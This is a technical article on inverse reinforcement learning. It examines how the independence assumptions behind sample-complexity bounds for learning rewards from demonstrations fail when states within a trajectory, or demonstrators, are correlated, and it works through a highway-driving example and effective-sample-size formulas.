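# Dependent demonstrations and the independence assumptions in reward-learning bounds

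## Demonstrations, rewards and what a bound counts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function, a rule that scores situations and actions by how desirable they are, from recorded behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). It is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to write down the trade-offs they make. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a good driver weighs following distance, speed, choice of lane and the nuisance of changing lanes. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted that they could put numbers on those weights.

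A finite set of demonstrations gives an imperfect estimate, and many theorems bound the error for a given number of demonstrations. Most of these theorems assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, but real recordings seldom meet that assumption. A car in the right lane now will almost certainly be there a tenth of a second later, and a demonstrator (the person or system whose behaviour is recorded) brings the same habits to every recording.

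### A driver choosing lanes

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after a given state and action, and a reward function. Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one demonstration.

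In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, a car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on the highway, so the driver has to steer round the traffic or hit it. The driver has five actions: steer to one of three lanes, or leave the road on the left or on the right. The simulator runs at ten steps a second. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which gave one trajectory of 1,200 samples per style. Fifteen features describe a state. Five mark the car's lane (counting the two off-road positions as lanes), and ten encode the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

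A linear reward is a weighted sum of such features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ is the list of feature values in state $s$ and $w$ the list of weights. Adding up over a trajectory $\tau$ gives its feature return,

$$\phi(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t),$$

and the trajectory's total reward is $w \cdot \phi(\tau)$. Abbeel and Ng discount the later terms; Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the plain sum. In the style that Abbeel and Ng called "nice", the driver spent 718 of the 1,200 samples in the right lane, 244 in the middle, 159 in the left and 79 off the road on the right, and hit nobody. Those counts are the lane part of the feature return. The algorithm attached a weight of 0.0318 to the right lane, 0.0078 to the middle, 0.0077 to the left, −0.0035 to the right-hand verge and −0.0767 to a collision, so the lanes contribute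 about 25.7 to the trajectory's score. For the "nasty" style, in which the driver hit as many cars as possible, the collision weight came out positive, at 0.2340.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

These weights are one explanation among infinitely many. Exactly one lane feature equals 1 at every step, so adding 0.01 to all five lane weights raises the score of every 1,200-step trajectory by 12 without changing their ranking. Doubling all the weights also preserves the ranking. If all the weights are zero, every way of driving is optimal, including the observed one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists constant rewards and rescaling alongside a less trivial source of ambiguity, pairs of different rewards under which the same observed behaviour is optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation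 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards induce exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

For one common model of the demonstrator the whole family has a short formula. Suppose the demonstrator favours better actions without always taking the best one, as if maximising reward plus a bonus for randomness of weight $\lambda$. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rewards compatible with a policy $\pi$ are then exactly

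$$R_f(s,a) = f(s) + \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[f(s') \mid s,a],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f$ is essentially any function of the state. With finitely many states that leaves one free number per state. A theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives the free function a meaning: it is the value function, the total reward (bonus included) that the demonstrator expects from each state onward, and behaviour alone leaves it arbitrary.

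A theorem about estimation error therefore needs a target that the data do determine. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the entire set of compatible rewards and measure the error as a distance between sets. Belomestny and colleagues select one compatible reward by a least-squares rule. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, select the centroid of a bounded part of the set because they want to use the reward in a new environment, where rewards that fitted equally well can lead to different behaviour. Abbeel and Ng do not try to recover the reward. They guarantee only that the learned policy scores nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true, unknown reward, and matching the demonstrator's expected feature values is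 enough for that. Skalse and colleagues treat the ambiguity as harmless if every compatible reward leads to the same result in the intended use.

The target matters for independence because it determines which average must be accurate. Matching behaviour under a linear reward requires an accurate estimate of the mean feature return, and each trajectory provides one value of the feature return. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the demonstrator's policy, using individual decisions as the data.

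### Hoeffding's inequality and the line that needs independence

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits, with stated probability, the gap between error on the sample and error on new data. The simplest ones rest on Hoeffding's inequality. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), each between 0 and 1, with mean $\mu$ and sample average $\bar X$. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$

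$$\Pr\big(|\bar X - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Equivalently, with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average lies within $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the true mean. This margin shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of draws, $n$, and requiring more confidence widens it only slightly.

Harvey (2020), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a proof in which the role of independence is easy to see. Independence is a fact about products (the expectation of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their expectations), while an average is a sum, so Harvey passes through the exponential function to turn the one into the other. For any $\lambda > 0$ (an auxiliary number here, unrelated to the bonus above), an elementary result known as Markov's inequality gives

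$$\Pr(\bar X - \mu \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (X_i - \mu)}\Big].$$

Then comes the line in question:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda (X_i - \mu)}\Big] = \prod_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda (X_i - \mu)}\big].$$

Each factor on the right is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ by Hoeffding's lemma, which Sutherland (2025) proves with this sharp constant in *Concentration Inequalities*. Setting $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$ bounds the whole expression by $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, and including errors in the other direction, by the same argument, doubles this bound.

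Suppose that the $n$ observations are all copies of a single one. The expectation on the left becomes $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda n (X_1 - \mu)}]$, which the lemma bounds only by $e^{\lambda^2 n^2/8}$, whereas independence gave $e^{\lambda^2 n/8}$. The best choice of $\lambda$ then yields $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2}$, the bound for one observation. Partial dependence falls between these cases, and much of the theory of dependent data consists of replacements for the line that uses independence. If each observation has mean $\mu$, the average also has mean $\mu$ regardless of dependence, but dependence can invalidate the bound on how far the average is from $\mu$.

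A learner also chooses the weights after seeing the data, so a guarantee has to cover all candidate rewards at once. This is easy with a linear reward. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in the demonstrator's estimated score is no larger than the worst error among the feature averages, and one can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each feature and add up the failure probabilities. The features don't have to be independent of each other for this to work. The lane features, for example, are completely dependent, since a car in the right lane is not in the left.

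Abbeel and Ng apply the inequality in this way to $m$ trajectories, and their driving experiment had $m = 1$. For a single feature, such as the share of time in the right lane, Hoeffding's inequality with $n = 1$ permits an error of 1.36 at 95% confidence. The feature always lies between 0 and 1, so this bound gives no information. Counting every sample as a draw gives $n = 1{,}200$ and a permitted error of 0.039, but the inequality does not justify that count, because it assumes independent draws and the samples come from one continuous drive. The learned controllers did reproduce all five styles, by qualitative comparison, so the two minutes of driving contained more information than the bound with $n = 1$ indicates.

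### Three levels of dependence

Inside a trajectory, the Markov model separates what is independent from what is not. In the notation of *IL-flOw* (2022), a paper on imitating a demonstrator from recorded states, the probability of a trajectory is a product,

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The factor $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ depends on the past only through the current state, so once that state is known, the action is a fresh draw from the policy, whatever the driver did earlier. A proof in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses this across a whole dataset. Given the states that the trajectories have visited up to some time, the actions taken at that time are independent draws from the demonstrator's policy. The conditioning has to stop at the present because later states carry information about earlier actions. For example,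 a car that turns up in the left lane must have steered left. Given the complete sequence of states, the actions are still independent of one another, but they no longer follow $\pi$.

The states have no such property. Averaging over the actions leaves a chain in which each state depends on the one before,

$$p_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a),$$

and at ten samples a second successive states are nearly identical. If the driver changed lanes a dozen times in two minutes, the 1,200 lane readings amount to thirteen stretches of constant lane. How many independent readings would have given the same precision (the effective sample size) depends on how fast the process forgets where it was (its mixing time). So "what does this driver do when a car appears ahead in the right lane?" and "how often is this driver in the right lane?" are questions of different difficulty, even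 when the same recording has to answer both. The independence of actions is also only as good as the model. A tired or irritated driver whose mood is missing from the recorded state will produce actions that depend on each other after all.

Dependence between trajectories comes from the demonstrator. Twenty drives by one person share that person's preference for the right lane, so they are correlated as a sample of drivers in general, and a twenty-first drive by the same person would not change that. This dependence does not arise in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's set-up, because the $n$ trajectories are i.i.d. draws under one expert policy, and that policy is all there is to learn.

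Demonstrators can also be statistically dependent. Drivers who learned from the same instructor or work for the same taxi company are not independent draws from the population of drivers, even if each contributes only one trajectory.

### What "new data" means

What the bound is meant to predict determines whether a shared habit counts as dependence. If the new data are further trajectories by the same demonstrator, that person's habits are part of the target. As long as each drive starts afresh and the driver does not learn along the way, the trajectories are i.i.d. for this purpose, and the right sampling unit is the trajectory.

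Often the aim is to learn the preferences of a population rather than one person. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of IRL, describe using recorded trajectories from freeway entry ramps to learn the safety and speed preferences of a typical driver facing a merge. The sampling unit is then the demonstrator. A thousand trajectories from one driver would pin down that driver's preferences but leave the typical driver's about as uncertain as after one draw from the population.

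The error bound depends heavily on what is counted as an independent draw. Suppose 20 independently chosen drivers each record 50 two-minute trajectories, giving 1.2 million samples in all, and the aim is to estimate the share of time spent in the right lane at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of at most 0.001 if every sample is treated as a draw, and 0.043 if all 1,000 trajectories are. For the population average, however, the independent quantities are the 20 drivers' own averages, and the error can reach 0.30. For one particular driver's future drives, the draws are that driver's 50 trajectories, and the bound is 0.19. These are worst cases, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the data. If the drivers hardly differed from one another, the estimate would be much better than 0.30 suggests, but that similarity would need separate evidence.

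New data may also come from a later time, when the distribution may have changed because the driver has gained experience or the road has a new bus lane. The draws may then be independent but not identically distributed, and increasing the number of states, trajectories or people does not fix that by itself. If conditions vary by season, a dataset from a single winter contains only one draw of the conditions, and a bound for next summer needs either recordings from many seasons or an explicit limit on how much behaviour can change.

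## Where reward-learning bounds assume independence

How the learner gets its data determines what a proof can treat as independent. In some theorems the learner receives whole trajectories, while in others it queries a simulator at will or works from a fixed dataset, so sample size may count different things in different bounds. Most of this theory dates from 2004 to 2023, and the bounds of 2025 and 2026 build on it. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still treat each trajectory as an independent draw, while Belomestny and colleagues work from single decisions.

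### Averages over whole trajectories

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee from 2004 uses independence exactly once. Suppose there are $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and $m$ trajectories, each with its own fresh draw of the starting state. For feature $j$ the learner wants the demonstrator's expected discounted sum $\mu_j$, and estimates it by the average over trajectories:

$$\mu_j = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_j(s_t)\Big], \qquad \hat\mu_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_j\big(s_t^{(i)}\big).$$

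The discount weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so one trajectory's sum lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ brings it into the range from 0 to 1, and Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the $m$ trajectories:

$$\Pr\big((1-\gamma)\,|\hat\mu_j - \mu_j| > \tau\big) \le 2e^{-2m\tau^2}.$$

Adding up the failure probabilities of the $k$ features (the union bound) gives $2k\,e^{-2m\tau^2}$. Abbeel and Ng now set $\tau = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2\sqrt{k})$. If no feature fails, each average is off by at most $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{k})$, and the Euclidean distance between the list of averages and the true list is at most $\sqrt{k}$ times that, or $\varepsilon/2$. Requiring the failure probability $2k\,e^{-m\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2/(2k)}$ to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ reproduces the published constants:

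$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The other half of $\varepsilon$ covers the error of the learning algorithm, which mixes policies until their expected feature sums are within $\varepsilon/2$ of the estimate. By the triangle inequality, the learned policy's expected feature sums are within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, and so is its score under any reward whose weights' absolute values sum to at most 1.

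Hoeffding's inequality takes one number per trajectory, so the steps within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way. The bound requires the same $m$ for a driver who picks a lane at the start and stays in it as for one who changes lanes every second. The sampling step doesn't use the Markov property either, so a driver's unrecorded bad mood doesn't invalidate that step as long as the mood doesn't carry over to the next drive.

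The drawback is that a long trajectory counts as a single draw. With 15 features, as in the driving simulator, $\gamma = 0.99$, 95% confidence and a permitted error of a tenth of the highest possible score, the formula gives about 19,200 trajectories. At two minutes each, that is 640 hours of driving. Much of that driving would barely matter, because with this discount factor everything after the first 46 seconds of each trajectory carries about 1% of the total weight.

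The formula also overstates how many trajectories are needed. Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm on 128-by-128 grids with 64 features and the same discount factor. For the same accuracy, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories, but a few were enough to bring the learned policy close to the demonstrator's performance. The learner was given the transition probabilities in these tests, so it needed the demonstrations only to estimate the feature sums.

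Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed the factor $k$ in front of the logarithm. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the reward weights that make the learner look worst against the demonstrator. The opponent's weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the largest error among the $k$ averages already limits the error in the score. The detour through Euclidean distance, which cost Abbeel and Ng a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ in accuracy and hence $k$ in sample size, is unnecessary. Syed and Schapire state outright that the trajectories are independent, and their condition is

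$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is at most a third of the final error $\varepsilon$. In the 15-feature example this comes to about 11,500 trajectories, provided that one knows in advance which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire believe that the saving extends to Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm, and dropping the factor of 15 there would leave about 1,280.

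Lazzati and Metelli rely on independence between trajectories in their 2025 bound too, but they use it to control coverage. One step of the proof limits the chance that $N$ trajectories all miss some state that the demonstrator visits. Let $S_E$ be the number of such states, and let $p$ be the smallest probability, over these states, that a single trajectory passes through the state. Then

$$\Pr(\text{some state missed}) \le \sum_s \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Pr(\text{trajectory } i \text{ misses } s) \le S_E\,(1-p)^N,$$

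and $N \ge \log(S_E/\delta)/p$ trajectories are enough to push this below $\delta$. With 50 states and $p = 0.02$, 346 trajectories suffice at 95% confidence. The product in the middle is where independence enters, much as in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. If the trajectories are one person's daily commute along a fixed route, a side street that the first drive misses is one that they all miss, and the bound fails however large $N$ is. The length of a trajectory matters only through $p$, since a longer drive has more chances to reach a rare state.

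### Querying a simulator at any state

A second line of work avoids the dependence between successive states by not using trajectories. The learner can give a simulator (called a generative model in the literature) any state and action, and the simulator returns a random next state. In the highway example, the learner could place the car in the left lane behind a truck, steer right, record the position a tenth of a second later, and start again from any state. One query has no effect on the next, so the next states returned by repeated queries at the same state and action are i.i.d. by construction.

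Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this idea. Their learner already knows the optimal policy and lacks only the transition probabilities. Write $a_1$ for the action that the policy prescribes, $P_a(i)$ for the list of next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $i$, and $P_{a_1}$ for the whole table of them under $a_1$. For a reward $R$ that depends only on the state, the policy is optimal exactly when

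$$F_{ai}\cdot R \ge 0 \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } a \ne a_1, \qquad F_{ai} = \big(P_{a_1}(i) - P_a(i)\big)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}.$$

The demonstrator would lose $F_{ai}\cdot R$, up to a factor of $\gamma$, by deviating once to action $a$ in state $i$. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward whose absolute values sum to 1 makes all these losses at least $\beta$. Suppose the learner estimates every entry of every $F_{ai}$ to within $\beta/2$ and, among the rewards that make all the estimated losses at least 1, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The demonstrator's policy is then also optimal for that reward under the true transition probabilities.

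With $S$ states, $A$ actions and at most $d$ possible next states after each action, the required number of samples is

$$m \ge \frac{64}{\alpha\beta^2}\left(\frac{(d-1)\gamma+1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)^2 \log\frac{4SA}{\delta}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ appears because Komanduru and Honorio's theorem relies less on a simulator than their basic lemma, which lets the learner start in any state. The theorem has one starting state, from which each state is reachable in a single step with probability at least $\alpha$. The proof in the longer version of the paper uses $m$ independent runs from that state, each in effect a two-step trajectory. Since the $S$ one-step probabilities add up to 1, $\alpha$ can't exceed $1/S$, so the sample requirement includes a further factor of at least $S$. The order the paper quotes, $d^2\log(SA)/\beta^2$, leaves this factor out.

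Komanduru and Honorio's experiments departed from the theorem by sampling several longer trajectories, with random starting states and random actions, and pooling all the transitions. On thirty random problems with five states and thirty with seven, their method succeeded in nearly every trial at a sample size of order $S^2\log(SA)/\beta^2$. For five states and their $\beta$ of about 0.0032, this is 7.9 million transitions, compared with 710 million from the full theorem at 95% confidence and the most favourable $\alpha$. Dependence within the trajectories therefore did not visibly hurt the method's performance. This is weak evidence for real demonstrations, however, because a process that takes random actions among five states becomes nearly independent of its past within a few steps, unlike a driver's behaviour on a highway. The theorem's $m$ counts observations of the environment, and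 the theorem has no term for the number of demonstrations because the policy is known from the start.

Metelli and colleagues make full use of the simulator. Each query names a state, an action and a stage $h$ between 1 and the horizon $H$ (the number of steps in an episode), and returns a next state and a fresh action by the demonstrator in the named state. Their simplest strategy queries every combination once per round and stops when the estimated error is small enough. The learner estimates the entire set of compatible rewards, and its error depends on the error in the next-state probabilities and on whether it has correctly identified which actions the demonstrator ever takes. How often the demonstrator takes an action doesn't matter, because in this model any action that an optimal demonstrator ever takes must be optimal.

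For this target they proved a lower bound, a number of queries that no algorithm can do without on the hardest problems:

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\Big),$$

up to constants. They obtain the two terms in the bracket from different constructions. For $\log(1/\delta)$, one action out of $A$ slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state, and the learner has to find out which action it is. For $S$, each action shifts the probabilities of about $S$ next states up or down in a hidden pattern, and there are exponentially many patterns to tell apart. An estimate of one average, such as the expected value of the next state under a single reward, would not bring in the extra $S$. But the distance between two sets of rewards depends on the worst reward in them, so the learner needs the whole next-state distribution.

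Querying every combination equally often achieves this order up to logarithmic factors, but the constants leave a wide gap. With 10 states, 5 actions, a horizon of 20, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.03$, the lower bound is about 147,000 queries, while the guarantee for the algorithm requires about 45 billion. These theorems show how the number of queries needed grows with the problem, but they are of little use for planning a dataset.

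The lower bound holds even though every reply from the simulator is an independent draw, so independence alone doesn't make the problem easy. Metelli and colleagues expect their construction to extend to a learner who sees only trajectories, but with a different measure of error. Some states may be so hard to reach that no realistic number of trajectories would make the reward accurate there. A learner who moves from a simulator to recorded behaviour loses both the independence of the draws and the choice of where to sample.

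### Fixed datasets

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, object that the simulator results depend critically on that way of sampling. They assume a fixed dataset of $K$ independent episodes of $H$ steps each, in which a behaviour policy chooses the actions. For every state visited, the demonstrator adds either an action of its own or a yes-or-no label for whether it might take the recorded action. When the behaviour policy is the demonstrator's own policy, the episodes are ordinary demonstrations.

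Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy by counting, then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the data are thin. It needs a number of episodes of order

$$K \approx \frac{H^4 S\, C^\star \log\mathcal{N}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\log\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the class of rewards and is at most of order $S$. The coefficient $C^\star$ compares where the data lie with where the reward will have to work. If a new policy spends ten times as much time in the left lane as the recorded drivers did, the left-lane states push $C^\star$ up accordingly. For ordinary demonstrations, judged on the states that the demonstrator visits, Zhao and colleagues set $C^\star = 1$ and save a factor of $H$, which leaves $H^3 S\log\mathcal{N}/\varepsilon^2$.

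These are counts of episodes because the algorithm keeps a separate table of transition probabilities for each stage $h$, using only observations from that stage. An episode passes through each stage once, so it adds at most one observation to any cell of a table. Observations in the same cell therefore come from different episodes, and independence between episodes is enough for each estimate. Different cells depend on each other, but the union bound holds anyway, as it did for Abbeel and Ng's features.

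With a separate table for each stage, the learner cannot pool data across stages. What happens on the road at second 30 doesn't improve the estimate for second 31, even if the physics is the same. Metelli and colleagues save a factor of $H$ by merging the stages when the transition probabilities don't change over time. This is safe with a simulator because all its replies are independent. But if a practitioner merges the stages of recorded drives, two observations in one cell may come from the same drive, and assuming that episodes are independent of each other doesn't make those two observations independent.

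Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, split the data in two. One dataset holds transitions, from which they estimate a model of the environment. The other holds the demonstrator's trajectories, and the learner picks the reward that makes the actions in them most likely, given the estimated model. Their bound limits the loss of likelihood that comes from errors in the model, and it counts transitions. Let $\Omega$ be the set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits and $S_E$ again the number of visited states. To keep the summed error in the next-state probabilities below $\varepsilon$, each pair in $\Omega$ needs

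$$N \ge \frac{c^2 S_E}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

observations, where $c$ is a number between 1 and 2 for the usual confidence levels. The statement of the result mentions only "data points", but the proof begins with $N$ i.i.d. samples on every pair in $\Omega$. This is the simulator assumption again, restricted to the places where the demonstrator goes.

In recorded trajectories, the number of visits to a state-action pair is random rather than fixed, depends on everything that happened earlier, and varies greatly from pair to pair. With 50 visited states, one action in each, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, each pair needs $N \approx 66{,}000$ samples. If the pairs were equally common, 3.3 million transitions would be enough, but if the rarest pair makes up one step in a thousand, the dataset needs about 66 million.

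The demonstrations don't enter the bound. Zeng and colleagues define the likelihood as an expectation over every trajectory the demonstrator might produce, which amounts to having infinitely many demonstrations. Their robot simulations used 5,000 demonstrations, but the theorem has no term for the error from using a finite number, or for dependence between them. The paper's fast-mixing assumption applies to simulated runs inside the estimated model, not to the demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues use it to show that their optimisation converges.

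### Entering the number of states as the sample size

Using the number of states in a trajectory bound, instead of the number of trajectories, shrinks the stated error by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ for trajectories of $T$ steps, as it did for the two-minute drive. This is an easy mistake to make because the states in a recorded dataset are easy to count. Using the state count in the other bounds causes different errors.

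| Bound | Sampling unit | Independence assumption | Target | What breaks if the number of states goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | Trajectory | Between trajectories; none inside them | A policy that scores within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator | The stated error is too small by up to $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Syed and Schapire | Trajectory | Between trajectories; none inside them | A policy that scores at most $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator, and possibly above | The same, with a smaller requirement to begin with |
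| Lazzati and Metelli (coverage step) | Trajectory | Between trajectories | At least one visit to every state that the demonstrator visits | $p$ is a chance per trajectory, and misses at successive steps do not multiply |
| Komanduru and Honorio | Short run from the starting state | Between runs | A reward for which the known policy is optimal | A long run can circle among a few states and leave the others unsampled |
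| Metelli and colleagues | Simulator query | Every reply is a fresh draw | The whole set of compatible rewards, accurate in every state | A large total can hide states with no data, where the guarantee fails |
| Zhao and colleagues | Episode | Between episodes | The set of compatible rewards, judged on the states that a chosen policy visits | The data look $H$ times as plentiful as they are |
| Zeng and colleagues | Transition, counted separately for each state-action pair | $N$ i.i.d. draws on every pair that the demonstrator visits | A reward with nearly the highest likelihood | The rarest pair may fall far short of $N$, and the number of demonstrations is missing altogether |

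## How correlation inside a trajectory enters the error

How much more information a long trajectory provides than a single draw depends on how strongly its states are correlated, and the formula for the variance of an average gives the exact relationship.

### Variance and effective sample size

Suppose we want to estimate the share of time a driver spends in the right lane from $m$ independent trajectories of $T$ steps each. Let $x_t$ be 1 if the car is in the right lane at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Assume the process is stationary, meaning that every $x_t$ has the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between two readings depends only on the number of steps between them. Let $\rho_k$ be the correlation between readings $k$ steps apart (lag $k$).

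The variance of one trajectory's average is a sum over all pairs of steps:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1T\sum_t x_t\Big) = \frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{Cov}(x_s,x_t).$$

Each of the $T$ terms with $s=t$ contributes $\sigma^2$. At lag $k$ there are $T-k$ pairs of steps, each pair occurs twice in the double sum, and each occurrence contributes $\sigma^2\rho_k$. Averaging over $m$ independent trajectories divides the result by $m$, because readings from different trajectories have zero covariance. The overall average $\bar x$ therefore has variance

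$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{mT}\Big[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\Big(1-\frac kT\Big)\rho_k\Big].$$

*Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions*, a text on simulations in particle physics, derives the formula for a single sequence the same way. If the readings are uncorrelated, the bracket equals 1. If every reading in a trajectory repeats the first one, the bracket equals $T$ and the variance is $\sigma^2/m$, the same as with one reading per trajectory.

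Since $N$ independent readings would give a variance of $\sigma^2/N$, the effective sample size is the total number of readings divided by the bracket:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{mT}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{T-1}(1-k/T)\,\rho_k}.$$

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses a version for long sequences, in which the weights $1-k/T$ equal 1 and the sum runs to infinity. But demonstrations are often short enough for the weights to matter. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Generalization error bounds for stationary autoregressive models*, explain that information is lost because observing the next reading adds little if it can be predicted well from past ones.

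### Three counts for one dataset

Take a driver who uses two lanes, stays in the current lane with probability 0.95 at each step and otherwise changes to the other. In the long run the car spends half its time in each lane, so $\sigma^2 = 1/4$. Each further step multiplies the correlation by $0.95-0.05=0.9$, which gives $\rho_k=0.9^k$. With $\rho=0.9$ and $T=200$, summing the series turns the bracket into

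$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}-\frac{2\rho\,(1-\rho^T)}{T(1-\rho)^2} \approx 19-0.9 = 18.1.$$

One hundred trajectories of 200 steps contain 20,000 states, equivalent to $20{,}000/18.1 \approx 1{,}105$ independent readings, or about 11 per trajectory. The standard error of the estimated share is 0.015, while treating the states as independent would give 0.0035. The formula for long sequences gives a slightly lower count, 1,053 readings, because it doesn't account for each trajectory starting afresh.

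Applying Hoeffding's inequality to whole trajectories counts the same dataset as only 100 draws and gives an error bound of 0.136 at 95% confidence. As in Abbeel and Ng's bound, the count would be the same for a driver who never leaves a randomly chosen starting lane. That driver's trajectory average has variance 0.25, and 100 is exactly right. For the driver who occasionally changes lanes, the variance is 0.0226, about an eleventh as large. The right count is therefore 20,000 only without correlation and 1,105 for the correlation in this example, while 100 is safe for any correlation within a trajectory.

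Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance into account, closes part of the gap between 100 and 1,105. Suppose each trajectory average has variance at most $v$ and lies within $b$ of its mean. The version that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\bar x-\mu| \le \sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2b\log(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

With $v=0.0226$ and $b=1/2$, the two terms are 0.041 and 0.037. The first is exactly the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 1,105 independent readings. The second guards against rare extreme trajectories and shrinks faster as the number of trajectories grows. With 1,000 trajectories, the terms are 0.013 and 0.004. In practice $v$ is unknown, but it can be estimated directly from the spread of the 100 trajectory averages, without estimating the correlation at each lag. A strict bound must then also allow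 for the error in this estimate.

The error also depends on whether the trajectories are stationary. If every recording starts in the right lane, the expected share of right-lane time over 200 steps is 0.525 instead of the long-run 0.5, and averaging over more trajectories will not remove the difference. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), on fluid-flow simulations, removes the start-up phase before computing an effective sample size. That is sensible if the target is the long-run share. But if a reward learner is meant to match the expected feature return of a whole demonstration, the opening steps are part of the target, and removing them would introduce an error.

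Negative correlation can push the effective sample size above the number of states. In an example from *Rosenthal's textbook*, a post on a statistics blog, a two-state process switches with probability 0.99 at every step. The correlations are then $(-0.98)^k$, and 20,000 states in trajectories of 200 estimate the share of time in one state as precisely as about 1.6 million independent readings would. This is because a process that alternates almost perfectly spends very nearly half of every trajectory in each state, whereas the share of heads in independent coin flips would typically be further from one half. In practice, the default algorithm in Stan, a program for statistical modelling, can produce draws that are negatively correlated at odd lags.

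In the two-lane example, the effective sample size of 1,105 applies only to estimating the share of time spent in each lane. Each decision to stay or change lanes is independent of the others, so the 19,900 observed transitions count as 19,900 independent draws for estimating the 0.95 probability of staying.

### A bound that contains the correlation

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour start from $n$ i.i.d. trajectories of $T$ steps and a reward that is linear in $d$ features, with a list of weights $\theta$. Let $J^\star(\theta)$ be the highest expected total reward that any policy can reach, counting the bonus for randomness (entropy), whose weight is $\beta$ here and was $\lambda$ in the formula for compatible rewards. The estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises

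$$\hat L(\theta)=J^\star(\theta)-\theta\cdot\hat\phi,\qquad \hat\phi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(\tau_i),$$

over weights of bounded length. This is entropy-regularised min-max IRL. The maximisation, inside $J^\star$, finds the best policy for a given reward, and the minimisation finds the reward under which the demonstrations fall least short of that policy.

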